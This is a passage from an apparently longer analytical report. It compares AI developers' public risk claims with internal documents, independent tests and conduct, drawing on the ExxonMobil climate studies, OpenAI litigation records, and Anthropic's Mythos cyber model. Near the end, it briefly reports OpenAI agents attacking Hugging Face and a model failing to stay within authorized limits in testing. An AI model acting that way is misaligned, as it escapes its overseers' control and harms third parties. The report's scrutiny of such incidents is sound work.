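Meta's understanding of the risk from biological weapons probably didn't change over that weekend, so the difference must come from the audience or the type of document. Meta's lawyers may have thought a catastrophe too remote to matter to shareholders in a company with more than $160 billion in annual revenue. Established companies also tend to update the previous year's risk factors, whereas Anthropic was writing its first set. But Anthropic's filing shows that securities law allows much broader warnings, so the law doesn't explain why Meta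 left them out.

The framework is also weaker evidence of concern than it seems. Meta had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one before the next summit, which took place in Paris a week after the framework appeared. Meta told specialists much more than investors about misuse, but it left loss of control out of both the framework and the list in the annual report. That omission matches the priorities Zuckerberg gave in his 2024 interview.

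## Public statements compared with internal documents

Comparisons of what a company tells different audiences cover only its statements to outsiders. Its essays, filings and testimony could all agree and still misrepresent what its staff believed. Internal documents can reveal such a discrepancy, and a study of the oil company ExxonMobil is the model for how to look for one.

### How the ExxonMobil study worked

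In 2015, journalists revealed memos in which Exxon's scientists had warned its managers about global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil, formed by the merger of Exxon and Mobil in 1999, replied that the journalists had cherry-picked their quotations. It challenged people to read all the documents. In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, gathered 187 documents about climate change: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and conference papers, and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles), all from the New York Times.

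The two researchers applied the same coding scheme to every document. They marked passages expressing acceptance or doubt that humans were warming the planet, then recorded whether the document as a whole expressed acceptance, doubt, both or neither. They did the same for whether the effects would be serious. They also noted any claim that stopping the warming would be impossible or would cost more than it was worth.

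Some of Exxon's internal doubt was justified at the time. Exxon's staff wrote in a 1982 internal briefing that there was not yet unambiguous evidence that the earth was warming, which was a fair summary of the science then. Supran and Oreskes therefore excused doubts expressed up to 1990 about whether the earth was warming, and doubts expressed up to 1995 about whether humans were causing it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, reached those conclusions in 1990 and 1995 respectively.

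| Type of document | Accepted human-caused warming, among those that took a position | Doubted that anyone could stop it at a reasonable cost | Mentioned that climate limits could leave fossil fuels unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 of 32 (9%) | 7 of 32 |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 39 of 47 (83%) | 2 of 72 (3%) | 7 of 72 |
| Other publications | 23 of 35 (66%) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 10 of 47 |
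| Advertorials | 3 of 26 (12%) | 23 of 36 (64%) | 0 of 36 |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position on the cause of warming, 21 (81 percent) expressed only doubt. The last column of the table comes closest to what critics of AI developers describe as selective emphasis. Exxon's staff discussed a danger to the company's own business in memos and technical papers, but the advertorials never mentioned it.

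The results on seriousness are weaker. Fourteen of the 17 internal papers that took a position at least partly accepted that the effects could be serious, while 13 of 21 advertorials expressed only doubt. The difference across all four groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but the difference between advertorials and peer-reviewed work narrowly was significant (p = 0.045).

The 80 percent figure for internal papers depends on not counting early doubts. If those doubts count, only three of 18 internal papers accept human-caused warming outright, 11 both accept and doubt it, and four only doubt it. The contrast with the advertorials remains, since 14 of the 18 internal papers still accept it at least in part, compared with five of 26 advertorials.

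Timing is a bigger problem. All but two of the internal papers are older than the IPCC's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. A memo from 1982 can't show what managers believed in 1997. The peer-reviewed work fills much of this gap, because the company's scientists continued to accept human-caused warming while its advertisements questioned it. One internal document is also close in date to a contrasting advertorial. In 1995, Mobil helped write an industry group's internal primer, which rejected the arguments of climate contrarians. In 1997, the year of the Kyoto climate negotiations, a Mobil advertorial said, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

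ExxonMobil could argue that it hid nothing because it published its scientists' work openly. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company did not suppress research, but they object that the typical peer-reviewed paper had been cited 21 times, while the advertorials, which cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars, reached millions of readers.

The archive also contains evidence of intent, which counting alone cannot provide. Exxon drew up a communications plan in 1980 for "opinion leaders who are not scientists", and by 1988–89 the plan's aims included emphasizing the uncertainty of the science. At least one advertorial went beyond emphasis. An ExxonMobil advertorial in 2000 used sea temperatures from a small part of the Atlantic to illustrate natural variability, and the scientist who produced the data called this "very misleading".

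### Checking Exxon's forecasts

The 2017 study showed what Exxon's scientists wrote, but not whether they were right. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the scientists' forecasts with the temperatures that followed. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers dated between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of the projections, often with outside researchers, and took the rest from other people's work.

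The researchers compared each projection's warming per decade, from the projection's publication to 2019, with the observed warming. They repeated the comparison after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels, because even a good climate model gives the wrong temperature if its emissions inputs are wrong. They counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between them included zero.

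Between 63 and 83 percent of Exxon's projections passed the test. On average, they predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matches the forecasts of academic and government scientists. Vague projections pass more easily, but Exxon's were about as precise as the independent ones. Exxon's scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000.

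Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as independent scientists did. That makes its advertisements look worse, but advertisements that dismissed the danger would have been misleading even if Exxon's scientists had sincerely predicted twice as much warming as occurred, because they would still have contradicted the company's best information. This matters for AI because nobody can yet compare a forecast of catastrophe with the outcome. Researchers could still compare developers' private forecasts with their public ones, or check private forecasts of nearer events, such as when a model would be able to write working malware.

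### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil first responded to the study in 2017 by pointing to a few sentences in two advertorials and questioning the researchers' motives. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, Oreskes and Supran (2017) answered that their sample had included both advertorials and denied that they had done the work for money. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which is linked to a family that has campaigned against ExxonMobil's climate policy, had paid for part of the study.

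A more serious response came in 2020, when Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a comment in the journal that had carried the study. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarises the comment, though the outlet is a party to the dispute because it had published many of the internal papers. Swarup objected that the researchers had examined only a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection that the campaign group Greenpeace had compiled. He also said that they had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's memos, although the two were separate companies until 1999. Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported that 25 of the 36 advertorials appeared before the merger.

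*Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answers the objection about sampling by noting that 4 percent or less of the companies' advertorials took a position on climate change, so most of the rest were irrelevant. In an addendum, Supran and Oreskes also tested the objection by searching newspaper archives themselves and screening 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on the cause of warming, 28 (72 percent) expressed only doubt. The original figure of 81 percent was therefore somewhat too high, but the conclusion held. Over the longer period from 1972 to 2009, the share was lower, at 51 percent, mainly because later advertisements accepted the problem more often.

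The objection about the merger was stronger. If one company writes the memos and another buys the advertisements, a difference between the memos and the advertisements shows that the companies disagreed. The researchers replied that ExxonMobil had inherited responsibility for both, which may be true in law but doesn't show that anyone at Mobil knew better. They answered the objection more effectively with new evidence, a 1983 Mobil report explaining that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet and that public alarm might lead to restrictions. They also found that ExxonMobil continued to publish advertorials expressing doubt about climate change after the merger.

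ExxonMobil had also hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a content analysis expert, to review the study. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*, she complained that the researchers had chosen documents inconsistently, had shown no evidence of how the public reacted, and had coded the texts themselves instead of using independent coders. Supran and Oreskes replied that the company had commissioned her review for its defence in court and that no journal had published it.

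Her payment is a reason for caution, but two of her points are valid regardless. Eight assistants screened the larger set of advertisements for relevance, but the two researchers again did the final coding, and both had publicly criticised the company. She is also right that a study of texts can't measure how many readers came away with a false belief. The study can still show that the company's public statements differed from what its scientists thought, and the difference is so large that biased coding is unlikely to explain all of it.

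### What such a study needs

Comparing public statements with internal documents depends first on knowing where the documents came from. The Exxon archive was small and incomplete, but the company itself had offered 22 of the 32 internal papers in its own defence, so it is hard to argue that its opponents chose all the damaging ones.

The private and public documents must also cover the same subject at about the same time. Even a careful study can easily fall short of this standard, as the scarcity of internal Exxon papers from the 1990s shows. Fields that change faster need closer matches. A five-year gap between a memo and an advertisement was tolerable in climate science, but five years ago hardly anyone outside the AI industry had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

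Researchers also need to apply one codebook to all the documents, and it has to record more than acceptance or denial. From 2005 on, most of ExxonMobil's advertorials that took a position accepted the problem, though almost always by implication, and 13 of those 15 used the word "risk". In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) used software to compare the vocabulary of 180 of the company's texts and found that in public it overused some terms, including "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy, and avoided others. AI developers seldom deny catastrophic risk outright, so a study of them would have to look for subtler differences like these.

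Researchers who compared Exxon's public statements with its internal documents could call a doubt about climate change unreasonable once the IPCC had settled the matter. Experts still disagree about extinction from AI, so researchers can compare a developer's public doubts with its private views, but they can't treat the doubts as unreasonable on their own.

### The OpenAI archive

The nearest equivalent for AI comes from a lawsuit that put thousands of pages of OpenAI's internal documents into the public record (The Standard, *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle*, 2026). Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024. He accused them of betraying the nonprofit mission that had persuaded him to give about $38 million, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI trial*. OpenAI called the suit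 a "baseless and jealous bid to derail a competitor"; Musk now owns a rival company, xAI.

The table sorts the best-known items by subject and compares each with what OpenAI or its founders told the public around the same time.

| Item | What it mainly concerns | Compared with public statements of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's emails to Musk, 2015 | Risk, and the race with Google | Agreement about the danger |
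| Ilya Sutskever's email to the other founders, January 2016 | Risk from sharing research | A gap |
| Brockman's diary, 2017 | Motives and control of the company | Neither on risk; a possible gap on nonprofit status |
| Mira Murati's testimony, 2026 | Governance: a safety review | Neither, because the disputed statement was internal |
| Documents in the New Yorker, 2026 | Governance and Altman's honesty | Mostly neither |

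### What the founders wrote to each other

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. In June he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". He had written publicly about the threat from superhuman AI that February, so the worries he expressed in private matched those he had expressed in public.

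The match between Altman's public statements and his private email is weaker evidence of sincerity than it appears, because he was trying to recruit a wealthy man already well known for fearing AI and may have written the email to persuade him.

One email exchange reveals a gap between what OpenAI's founders said about risk in public and in private. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, emailed the other founders about an article arguing that openness could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant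 that everyone would benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

Read literally, the public statements were compatible with this plan. OpenAI had not promised to publish forever, and people can "have AI" as customers without seeing how it works. But someone who read the launch announcement would probably have concluded that the founders considered openness safe, when at least some of them expected it to become dangerous. OpenAI first told the public that safety concerns would reduce its publishing in its April 2018 charter, more than two years after the launch. The delayed disclosure concerned a risk as well as a business decision.

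Even so, one email exchange can't show a pattern. OpenAI also had its own reason for releasing it in March 2024, which was to show that Musk had accepted the change he was complaining about.

The founders also worried in private about who would control a powerful AI, which is a structural risk. In a September 2017 email, Sutskever warned Musk that the corporate structure under discussion could give him absolute control, and reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", meaning rule by one person through artificial general intelligence. In its charter seven months later, OpenAI said it would avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Both documents express the same concern, but only the email names someone at OpenAI as a possible source of the danger. Counting both as mentions of structural risk would hide this difference.

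These emails contain few numerical estimates of danger. The probability Musk gave in December 2018, "0%", was for OpenAI staying relevant beside Google without a dramatic change.

### Brockman's diary and the verdict

Brockman's diary drew the most attention at the trial. In the fall of 2017, while the founders were arguing about who should run the company, he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he asked himself the title's question, about his own wealth, days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In another entry that fall, he worried that a commitment to the nonprofit would prove to be a lie if the founders adopted a for-profit structure three months later.

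These entries concern money and control. They suggest that Brockman was thinking about personal wealth while OpenAI presented itself as a charity, and they may show a gap between what he told Musk and what he was considering. They don't show that he thought AI was safer or more dangerous than OpenAI was telling people, since he could have wanted to make a billion dollars from the technology and also feared it. OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary selectively, and that Musk had himself joined discussions about a for-profit company and demanded to be its chief executive.

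In May 2026, the jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors found that he had sued too late, so they did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Nobody had asked them whether the company described catastrophic risk honestly, so the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI misled the public about it.

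### Accounts of OpenAI's safety reviews

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024 and now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. In a video deposition played at the trial, she said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

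Murati was under oath, which gives her account some weight, but she had fallen out with Altman before he returned from his brief dismissal in November 2023, and she now competes with him. Her testimony concerns what one executive told another, so it would be evidence about public candour only alongside a public statement from the same period, such as a claim that every new model had passed the safety board. It doesn't show that the model was dangerous, or that anyone at OpenAI thought so.

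Sutskever made broader complaints. He testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He said most of its screenshots came from Murati, so her testimony and his memo aren't independent evidence.

In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drawing on Sutskever's memos and on private notes that Dario Amodei kept while at OpenAI. Like the memos, the notes mostly concern whether colleagues could trust Altman. One episode in the article involves safety more directly. In late 2022, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved several contentious features of GPT-4, but when Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel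 hadn't approved all of them. The journalist Keach Hagey had described the episode in her 2025 book, *The Optimist*.

If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's directors received a more reassuring picture of its safety checks than the records supported. That would matter to the public too, because developers ask people to trust their internal checks. But the documents don't contain a private estimate of catastrophic risk that OpenAI contradicted in public, and around the time of the disputes, Altman signed a statement that compared AI with nuclear war.

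OpenAI can answer the broader charge with a law firm's review of Altman's dismissal. In March 2024, it announced that the review had found the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the company's statements to investors and customers. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached them. After the New Yorker article appeared, Altman wrote that he wasn't proud of avoiding conflict or of how he had handled his dispute with the old board.

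### What leaked and litigated documents leave out

Litigants choose exhibits to win. If a company's files hold 10,000 messages about AI risk and 1 percent of them contradict its public statements, the plaintiff's lawyer can file 50 messages that all contradict those statements, and the company's lawyer can file 50 that are all consistent with them. No one can estimate the share of contradictory messages from the exhibits without knowing how many messages there were and how each side searched them.

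Musk's case was about OpenAI's corporate structure, so neither side had much reason to look for forecasts of disaster. The lack of private risk estimates in the exhibits is therefore little evidence that none exist. Communications with company lawyers are usually exempt from disclosure, and other records are sometimes deleted. Sutskever said he sent his memo as a self-deleting email because he feared leaks. In 2023, a federal judge in an antitrust case found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages.

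Old emails are also weak evidence of present beliefs. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product when its founders discussed Google and dictatorship, and several of those founders have left. An email from 2015 could show that Altman's fear predated his commercial interest in it, but not that he still felt it when he signed the extinction statement in 2023 or testified to Congress in 2025.

The Exxon comparison can also mislead people about what to look for. Exxon's memos were damaging because they showed that its scientists were more worried than the company admitted in its advertisements. At a developer that already warns of extinction, a memo expressing fear would only confirm the warning. The damaging document there would show a lack of concern, for instance a message in which an executive admits that nobody at the company believes in the danger but investors like hearing about it. Memos expressing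 fear would be revealing at companies whose leaders play the danger down, such as Meta or Nvidia, but the OpenAI case couldn't be expected to produce memos from those companies.

No published study appears to have compared an AI developer's internal documents with its public statements, as Supran and Oreskes did for ExxonMobil, and the documents available so far wouldn't support such a study. The OpenAI papers come from an archive of unknown size, concentrate on a few people and years, and rarely discuss the same risk as a public statement of the same date. A historian could still code and compare OpenAI's emails and blog posts from 2015–2018, but the result would describe a small nonprofit, not the company OpenAI has become. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic might eventually produce better material, but investigators usually keep such documents confidential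 unless a case goes to court.

### What former employees and whistleblowers can add

People who have worked at a developer can describe conversations that nobody wrote down. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that AI companies had substantial private information about how dangerous their systems were and how well their protections worked, and only weak obligations to share it. Internal documents could confirm such a gap between what companies know and what they disclose, but the letter gives no examples.

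Specific claims are more useful because others can check them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this at first and confirmed it after the article appeared. Like most of the evidence from the trial, his statement was about governance, but Microsoft's confirmation makes it far stronger than an unsupported recollection.

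Former employees are not representative of a developer's staff. Those who leave in protest are probably more alarmed than those who stay, who have shares whose value depends on the company's success. Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic is good evidence that some staff share the fears their employer expresses in public, but weak evidence of how many do. An anonymous survey of everyone at a developer, with questions that matched its public statements, would give a better estimate.

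Contracts have also kept people quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and released former staff from the agreements. Their silence before that is therefore very weak evidence that they had nothing to report.

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, and a misleading account of catastrophic risk has often been legal. California's SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects certain employees who report violations of the act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. A covered employee who knew that a public safety claim contradicted internal test results could therefore report it with legal protection.

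The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It would not cover a press officer who drafted the misleading statement or a contractor who ran the tests. The law also does not protect someone who goes to a journalist, so the public might learn of a complaint only if officials acted on it. In the European Union, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they protect public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when officials have failed to respond.

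SB 53 may also be creating the archive that researchers lack. It requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, but an official could compare each one with what the company's executives said publicly on the same subject that quarter, without relying on a litigant's choice of exhibits. The summaries would be less candid than Exxon's old memos, because companies write them knowing that the government will read them.

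## Public statements compared with test results and conduct

Few outsiders read a developer's internal risk assessments, but anyone can compare its public warnings with independent tests and with what the developer does next. If the developer believes a warning, tests should tend to support it, and the developer should be willing to give something up because of it.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

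On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It said Mythos had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that if such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

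Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It also published a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first model card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't releasing commercially.

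Outsiders could check only some of these claims immediately. Anthropic described a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description that changes if anyone alters the text. When Anthropic later releases a description, readers can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the same text by April. But a hash can't show that a flaw is serious or that thousands more exist. For those claims, Anthropic relied largely on the model's own severity ratings. Its contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of them. That agreement is encouraging, but the contractors left most of the "thousands" unreviewed.

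### Altman's objection

Two weeks later, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to a company that announces "we have built a bomb, we were about to drop it on your head" and then offers to sell a bomb shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in technology use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

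Soon afterwards, OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted defenders. OpenAI had released the ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public and kept back a version that refuses fewer security requests, whereas Anthropic had kept back the whole model. Still, OpenAI evidently thought that some of these abilities were too dangerous to sell to everybody. Although the restriction on Mythos brought Anthropic good publicity, OpenAI's decision makes it harder to argue that publicity must have been the reason for it.

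### Attempts to reproduce the findings

Sceptics tried to show that Mythos was not exceptional. AISLE, a company that sells its own AI tools for finding software flaws, gave eight other models the code containing one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted it, including a small model that anyone can download.

AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, however, which is much of the work. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code) and ten of them contain serious flaws. A model that catches all ten but also wrongly flags a fifth of the sound ones will produce 1,998 false alarms. Only about one warning in 200 will be real, and somebody has to check them all. Some of the small models did flag code that its maintainers had already repaired. AISLE's result therefore shows that cheap models can recognise a flaw when given the right code, but not that they could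 have found thousands on their own.

Maintainers who used Mythos on their own software reached mixed conclusions. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in the Firefox browser, but said it had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Mythos had labeled five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed, but his team accepted only one, of low severity. Curl is unusually well tested, so it may be a poor guide to other software, but his experience is a good reason not to accept the model's own count of flaws without checking it.

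### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute, which sells no products, tested Mythos. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier. The institute also ran a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

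Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one. But the results support Anthropic's main claim that the model was a large step beyond its predecessors.

Within weeks, the institute found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well, finishing the same simulation in two of ten attempts. This confirmed Anthropic's prediction that other developers would soon have similar abilities. Keeping Mythos from the public therefore gave defenders only a short head start, after which they depended on the safeguards around a rival's model.

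On the evidence so far, Anthropic described Mythos's abilities fairly, but the number of serious flaws is less certain. Anthropic raised the total found with Claude to more than 33,000 in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but this too is its own count. The company's warning would have been an exaggeration if the institute had found Mythos no better than Opus 4.6, or if maintainers in general had rejected most of its reports, as curl's did. It would also have been strong evidence against the warning if a small model had searched whole programs and found the same flaws with as few false alarms.

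Anthropic's prediction of severe consequences is harder to judge. A year without major attacks could mean that Anthropic overstated the danger, or that its partners repaired the flaws in time. Attacks on software that nobody repaired would be a better test. If those attacks didn't increase after many people had unrestricted access to similar models, the prediction would look too pessimistic.

### The GPT-2 precedent

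Critics of the Mythos announcement often recalled GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released a small version and withheld the full one, citing concerns that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It then released larger versions in stages. Two graduates of Brown University built their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

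When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, it called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. People now tend to remember the episode as a false alarm about a model "too dangerous to release", which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. Its cautious forecast of misuse wasn't necessarily an exaggeration just because it turned out wrong, since the lack of misuse became known only after the staged release had begun.

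OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 was mostly about what people would do with fluent text, which no laboratory test could settle. Anthropic's 2026 warning was largely about what a model could do to software, which the software's maintainers and a government institute could test within days or weeks. The GPT-2 case is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of social harm, but a weaker reason to doubt a measured capability.

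### Testing a reassurance

Reassuring statements need the same checks as warnings. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would dramatically speed up AI research by automating it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the assessment and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. These criticisms were of the argument, and the conclusion could still have been correct.

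Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, was less reassuring. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, partly because its models now scored close to the maximum on its best tests, so it could no longer use them to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

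In the August report, Anthropic also admitted that for eleven months it had run conversations between its models and contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. These conversations included 133 million exchanges (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, and in August it downgraded the verdict it had given then. The company said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to Webull, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

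Anthropic's warning about Mythos held up better than its reassurances from two months earlier. Two examples from one company can't establish a general tendency, but they don't fit the theory that Anthropic always exaggerates danger. The company had underestimated a weakness in its own safeguards, apparently unknowingly, and outsiders could not have detected the error from the February report alone.

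### Computing power for safety

Training and studying models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or "compute", so the share a developer gives to safety research is a rough measure of how much it values that research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and announced a new team to work out how to control it. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

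Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received close to the promised computing power and that managers routinely rejected its requests for more. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

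The pledge's wording makes it hard to tell exactly what OpenAI owed. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The 20 percent was also based on the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, OpenAI owed 20. If its yearly use then doubled from 100 units to 200, 400 and 800, it would use 1,500 units in four years, and the 20 units would be 1.3 percent of the total, probably far less than most people imagined when they heard "20 percent."

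OpenAI could also argue that it had pledged the compute to a problem rather than to one team, and that it had four years to deliver. It did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, replying to Leike, said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. They described putting more weight on testing the models then in development and less on theories about controlling future ones. That is a reasonable view of safety research, but it doesn't explain why the company rejected the team's requests while the pledge still stood. OpenAI either broke the pledge or worded it too loosely for anyone to judge whether it had been kept.

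In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was about 12 percent in research carried out by AI (Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The company called the figures conservative because it had counted work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. It also cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, since some safety research depends more on people than on machines (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

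This 6 percent and OpenAI's 20 percent measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that Anthropic cares less. OpenAI promised a share of a fixed stock of computing power, while Anthropic measured a share of the computing power used for research in one week, which leaves out the computing that serves its customers. If half of Anthropic's compute went to research, for example, safety would get 3 percent of the total. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, does not make this distinction and describes the same figures as the share of the company's computing resources that went to "safety monitoring".

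A single week may also be unrepresentative, and Anthropic chose both the week and the definition of safety work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators inside to monitor such figures. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further and proposes a required minimum of compute for safety, which auditors would enforce. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results that this compute produced, so they would have little reason to disguise work on their next products as safety research, and auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety.

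Even the 6 percent figure doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere. Someone who believed catastrophe was likely might expect a much larger share, but an executive with the same belief could think that safety research lacked good ideas rather than computers. Repeated measurements would be more useful. If the warnings grew stronger while the share fell, the company would need to explain the discrepancy.

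### Promises to pause

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not necessarily hold back a dangerous model if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would help nobody if rivals carried on.

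A sincere person could accept that argument, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Pledging to pause was easy while the danger was distant, and the company withdrew the pledge as it came closer to having to honour it. Its competitors had also become stronger by then, so the timing doesn't prove bad faith, but it suggests that readers should give little weight to a voluntary promise that the company can rewrite before having to keep it.

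Anthropic was not the only developer to weaken its pledge to pause. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the industry's weakened pause pledges "moving the goalposts". OpenAI had said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company bases its standards on its competitors', the least careful company can lower the standards for all of them. The developers' documents for controlling danger would then add to the structural risk of racing.

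### Pauses that happened

Several companies slowed down in 2026 after their own systems caused trouble. In August, OpenAI announced that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. In late September, it announced a broader halt to training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

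The table compares the companies' reasons with the ways in which each step might also have helped them.

| Step in 2026 | What the company gave up | Its stated reason | Possible benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
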